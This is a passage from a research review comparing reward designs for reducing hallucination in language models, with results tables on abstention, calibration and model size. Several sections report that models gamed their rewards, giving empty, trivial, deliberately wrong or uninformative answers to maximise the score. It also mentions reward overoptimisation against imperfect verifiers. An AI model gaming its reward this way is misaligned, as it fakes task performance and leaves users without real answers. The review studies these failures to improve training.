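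More elaborate rewards did not improve truthfulness. In one scheme, the researchers gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on any question that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This lowered the score at L = 1 from 37.2 to 32.7, which they attribute to labels that no longer matched what the model knew. Rewarding good reasoning as well as good answers did not help either. Other researchers are more optimistic about rewarding reasoning. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes FSPO, a 2025 method that rewards factual correctness at each reasoning step.

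GRPO struggles to correct a model that abstains too often. If all eight replies in a group are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. The pull towards the original model also fades as the probability of abstaining approaches 1, because almost every sample is then an abstention. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes both problems.

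Some newer methods vary the incentive by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on models that search the web, estimates the chance p that the model will answer a question correctly and sets the reward for abstaining at roughly 1 − p. At a 30% chance of success, the model gets about 0.7 for abstaining and an average of 0.3 for answering, while at 80% answering is better, by 0.8 to about 0.2. The method reduces the reward for abstaining if the model starts to abstain too often. *TIAR* (2026) also adapts to the difficulty of each question, but it changes the advantages instead of the reward.

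### Correctness plus a score for stated confidence

Damani and colleagues reward a model for being right and for knowing how likely it is to be right:

reward = o − (c − o)²

As before, o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. For HotpotQA, the verifier checks whether the answer exactly matches the reference answer. The team trained on 20,000 questions and removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of them, to include questions whose answers were uncertain.

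The trained model answered 62.1% of the HotpotQA test questions correctly, almost the same as the 63.0% reached when only correctness was rewarded, but its calibration error was 0.03 rather than 0.37. On the six unfamiliar datasets, its accuracy was 56.2% rather than 53.9%, and its calibration error was 0.21 rather than 0.46. The improvement in calibration carried over only partly, and a gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large.

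The model always answers, so this does not reduce hallucination. On HotpotQA it gave slightly more wrong answers than the model trained on correctness alone, 37.9% against 37.0%. The benefit comes when a user or program acts on the stated confidence, for example by withholding answers whose confidence is below a chosen level.

The form of the confidence term affects whether the model tries to answer at all. When the researchers trained on the Brier term alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. They then kept the reward for correctness but replaced the Brier term with the logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy applied to whether the answer is right. If the best answer has a probability p of being right, honest confidence now earns an average of

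p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is below zero unless p is above about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so it is the better choice on any question where p is below that threshold. In a small prediction game with five options, the model trained with the logarithmic reward almost always gave an invalid answer and scored 0%, while the model trained with the Brier term scored 34.4%. The logarithmic version reached 59.5% on HotpotQA, so the incentive does not always cause this collapse.

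Damani and colleagues also compared their method with training on a reward of 1 for right answers, 0.5 for abstentions and 0 for wrong answers. The model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the test didn't allow abstentions and required confidence figures that the model hadn't been trained to give.

### Full marks only for answers without a detected error

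Tong Chen and colleagues use a reward that works for both short and long answers. The reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, reads the whole answer at once, alongside extracts from web pages that the team gathered before training. This is two to four times as fast as checking claims separately with VeriScore.

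An abstention contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. The only incentive to answer is the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, answers wrongly 70% of the time and abstains 10% of the time. The model with the highest possible score drops the wrong answers and keeps right answers and abstentions in their original ratio, so it answers correctly 67% of the time and abstains 33% of the time.

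At β = 0.001, the setting used for the larger model, this incentive is extremely weak. The ideal model diverges from the original by 1.2 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.0012. A model that always abstains diverges by 2.3 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.0023, so it loses only about a thousandth of a point by never answering. In one test with β = 0.001, the model did learn to write very short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

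The results are nevertheless good. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on prompts from real conversations and tested it on separate benchmarks. On PopQA, which asks short questions about facts of varying popularity, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. The paper's abstract reports these reductions as 44.4% and 21.7%, but those are percentage points, and the relative reductions are 62% and 43%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy on both tests was as high as before training, so the model had not forgotten the facts.

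In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore made about 16 fewer unsupported claims per biography. This is reassuring because the reward does not penalise invented details that no document mentions, whereas the test counted them as errors.

The claim that the model kept its other skills needs more caution. Its average score over ten benchmarks rose from 61.6 to 62.2, but the team stopped training if its score on any of them fell by more than 10%, which ruled out a large loss. A comparison model trained on VeriScore lost 23% on one of the benchmarks, which suggests that the rule did not limit its losses in the same way.

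### Balancing precision, detail and relevance

For long answers, Xilun Chen and colleagues combine three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's)

T is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts, and F is the number it finds support for. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. If λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, an answer that has 30 supported claims out of 40 and that the judge prefers earns 0.73 + 0.03 + 0.10 ≈ 0.87, with each term rounded.

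The first term implicitly penalizes errors. Adding a claim raises F/(T + 1) on average only if the claim's chance of being supported is above the current value of F/(T + 1). This threshold is 73% for an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, but 24% for an answer with 10 out of 40, so the reward discourages guessing least on the subjects where the model is least accurate. A larger λ lowers these thresholds. At λ = 0.1, the 73% threshold falls to about 65%.

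The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

| λ | μ | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Share supported | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | |
| 0 | 0.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
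| 0.01 | 0.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

The paper's main model uses λ = 0, so its results come from rewarding only precision and relevance. This model made half as many unsupported claims as the original model and still gave more detail.

The improvement appeared on all six benchmarks, although the team had trained only on prompts generated by another model. On the hard set of the FACTORY benchmark, the share of supported claims rose from 22.2% to 54.8%. For the final tests, the researchers used the original VeriScore with a stronger judge and different models from those in the training reward. This lowers the risk that the model had only learned the quirks of one checker, but no person checked the answers.

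Tong Chen and colleagues report that rewarding VeriScore lowers the quality of answers, while their own reward, a contradiction check, does not. They describe training their comparison model on VeriScore alone. Xilun Chen and colleagues had found the same problem when they rewarded precision alone, and they fixed it by adding the relevance term. The comparison therefore does not show that the contradiction check is better than the complete reward that Xilun Chen and colleagues used.

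Both rewards require evidence from the web. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by using a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a model that scores truthfulness. The checklist also rewards coverage of the relevant facts, which a precision measure cannot do.

### Results on short questions

The table compares the rewards by the number of right and wrong answers per 100 short-answer questions, before and after training. The Llama and Qwen3 models had no documents to consult. Training did not use PopQA, GPQA or the question sets labelled "Unseen sets".

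| Reward | Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Llama 3.1 8B | CRAG | 40 → 43 | 45 → 57 | −4 → −14 |
| Correctness only | Llama 3.1 8B | three unseen sets | 29 → 35 | 56 → 65 | −26 → −31 |
| 1, 0 and −1 | Llama 3.1 8B | CRAG | 40 → 39 | 45 → 16 | −4 → 22 |
| 1, 0 and −1 | Llama 3.1 8B | three unseen sets | 29 → 28 | 56 → 22 | −26 → 6 |
| Correctness and Brier term | Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 40 → 62 | 60 → 38 | −21 → 24 |
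| Correctness and Brier term | Qwen2.5 7B | six unseen sets | 53 → 56 | 47 → 44 | 7 → 12 |
| No contradiction found | Qwen3 8B | PopQA | 20 → 18 | 71 → 27 | −51 → −9 |
| No contradiction found | Qwen3 8B | GPQA | 49 → 44 | 50 → 28 | −1 → 16 |

It is hard to tell which reward is best by comparing rows for different models, because the questions and starting points also differ. The large gain on HotpotQA, for example, came from training a base model to do the task, and a reward for correctness alone produced the same gain. The Llama rows allow a fair comparison because the two rewards differ only in the value they give an abstention. That value determines whether wrong answers rise or fall.

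Most of the unseen sets contain questions with short, checkable answers, so the results show that abstaining carries over to new questions of a familiar kind. They are weaker evidence that it would carry over to legal advice or historical explanation.

### What developers have disclosed

Meta researchers worked on two of these methods, the three-valued reward and the method for long answers. Both teams retrained existing open models as an experiment, so their papers do not show how Meta trains its products.

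The OpenAI and Anthropic documents discussed earlier report how finished models behave, but they give no reward formula. Anthropic's net score uses the same values as the reward in *TruthRL*, but the company presented it as a way to grade models. A reward that penalises errors could explain why OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained so much more often than o4-mini, but so could other kinds of post-training.

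Wei and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's models. After training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 gave wrong answers to 21.0% of questions across the four sets, compared with 28.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5 still scored higher at L = 1, with 36.8 against 29.9, because it got more questions right.

### Model size and the missing scaling law

Nobody appears to have published a scaling law for a factuality reward, meaning a fitted formula that predicts the hallucination rate from model size, training compute or the number of labelled answers. The closest evidence comes from six models that Wei and colleagues trained with the same reward. The table gives right and wrong answers on CRAG, with documents, before and after training.

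| Model | Parameters | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 45.1% → 38.1% | 45.4% → 16.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 47.0% → 48.9% | 45.1% → 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 56.2% → 58.2% | 27.1% → 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 58.5% → 57.9% | 26.4% → 17.3% |

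Before training, the larger models gave far fewer wrong answers than the smaller ones. After training, the rate of wrong answers was between 16% and 22% at every size, and within the Qwen2.5 family it rose slightly with size. Size now mainly affected the number of right answers. A small model that abstains when unsure can give as few wrong answers as a large one, but it leaves more questions unanswered.

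If this pattern holds elsewhere, a formula based on size alone would predict little about hallucination after such training. Six models from two families, tested on one set of questions, are too few to show that it does. The judge was also a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which may have favoured the largest model.

A useful formula would also have to account for the verifier's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, cited in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, fits curves for a related problem, in which the true quality of a model's answers first rises and then falls as the model trains harder against an imperfect reward. Those curves describe learned rewards for general preferences. A factuality reward would need its own measurements, using a more reliable checker to determine the true hallucination rate.
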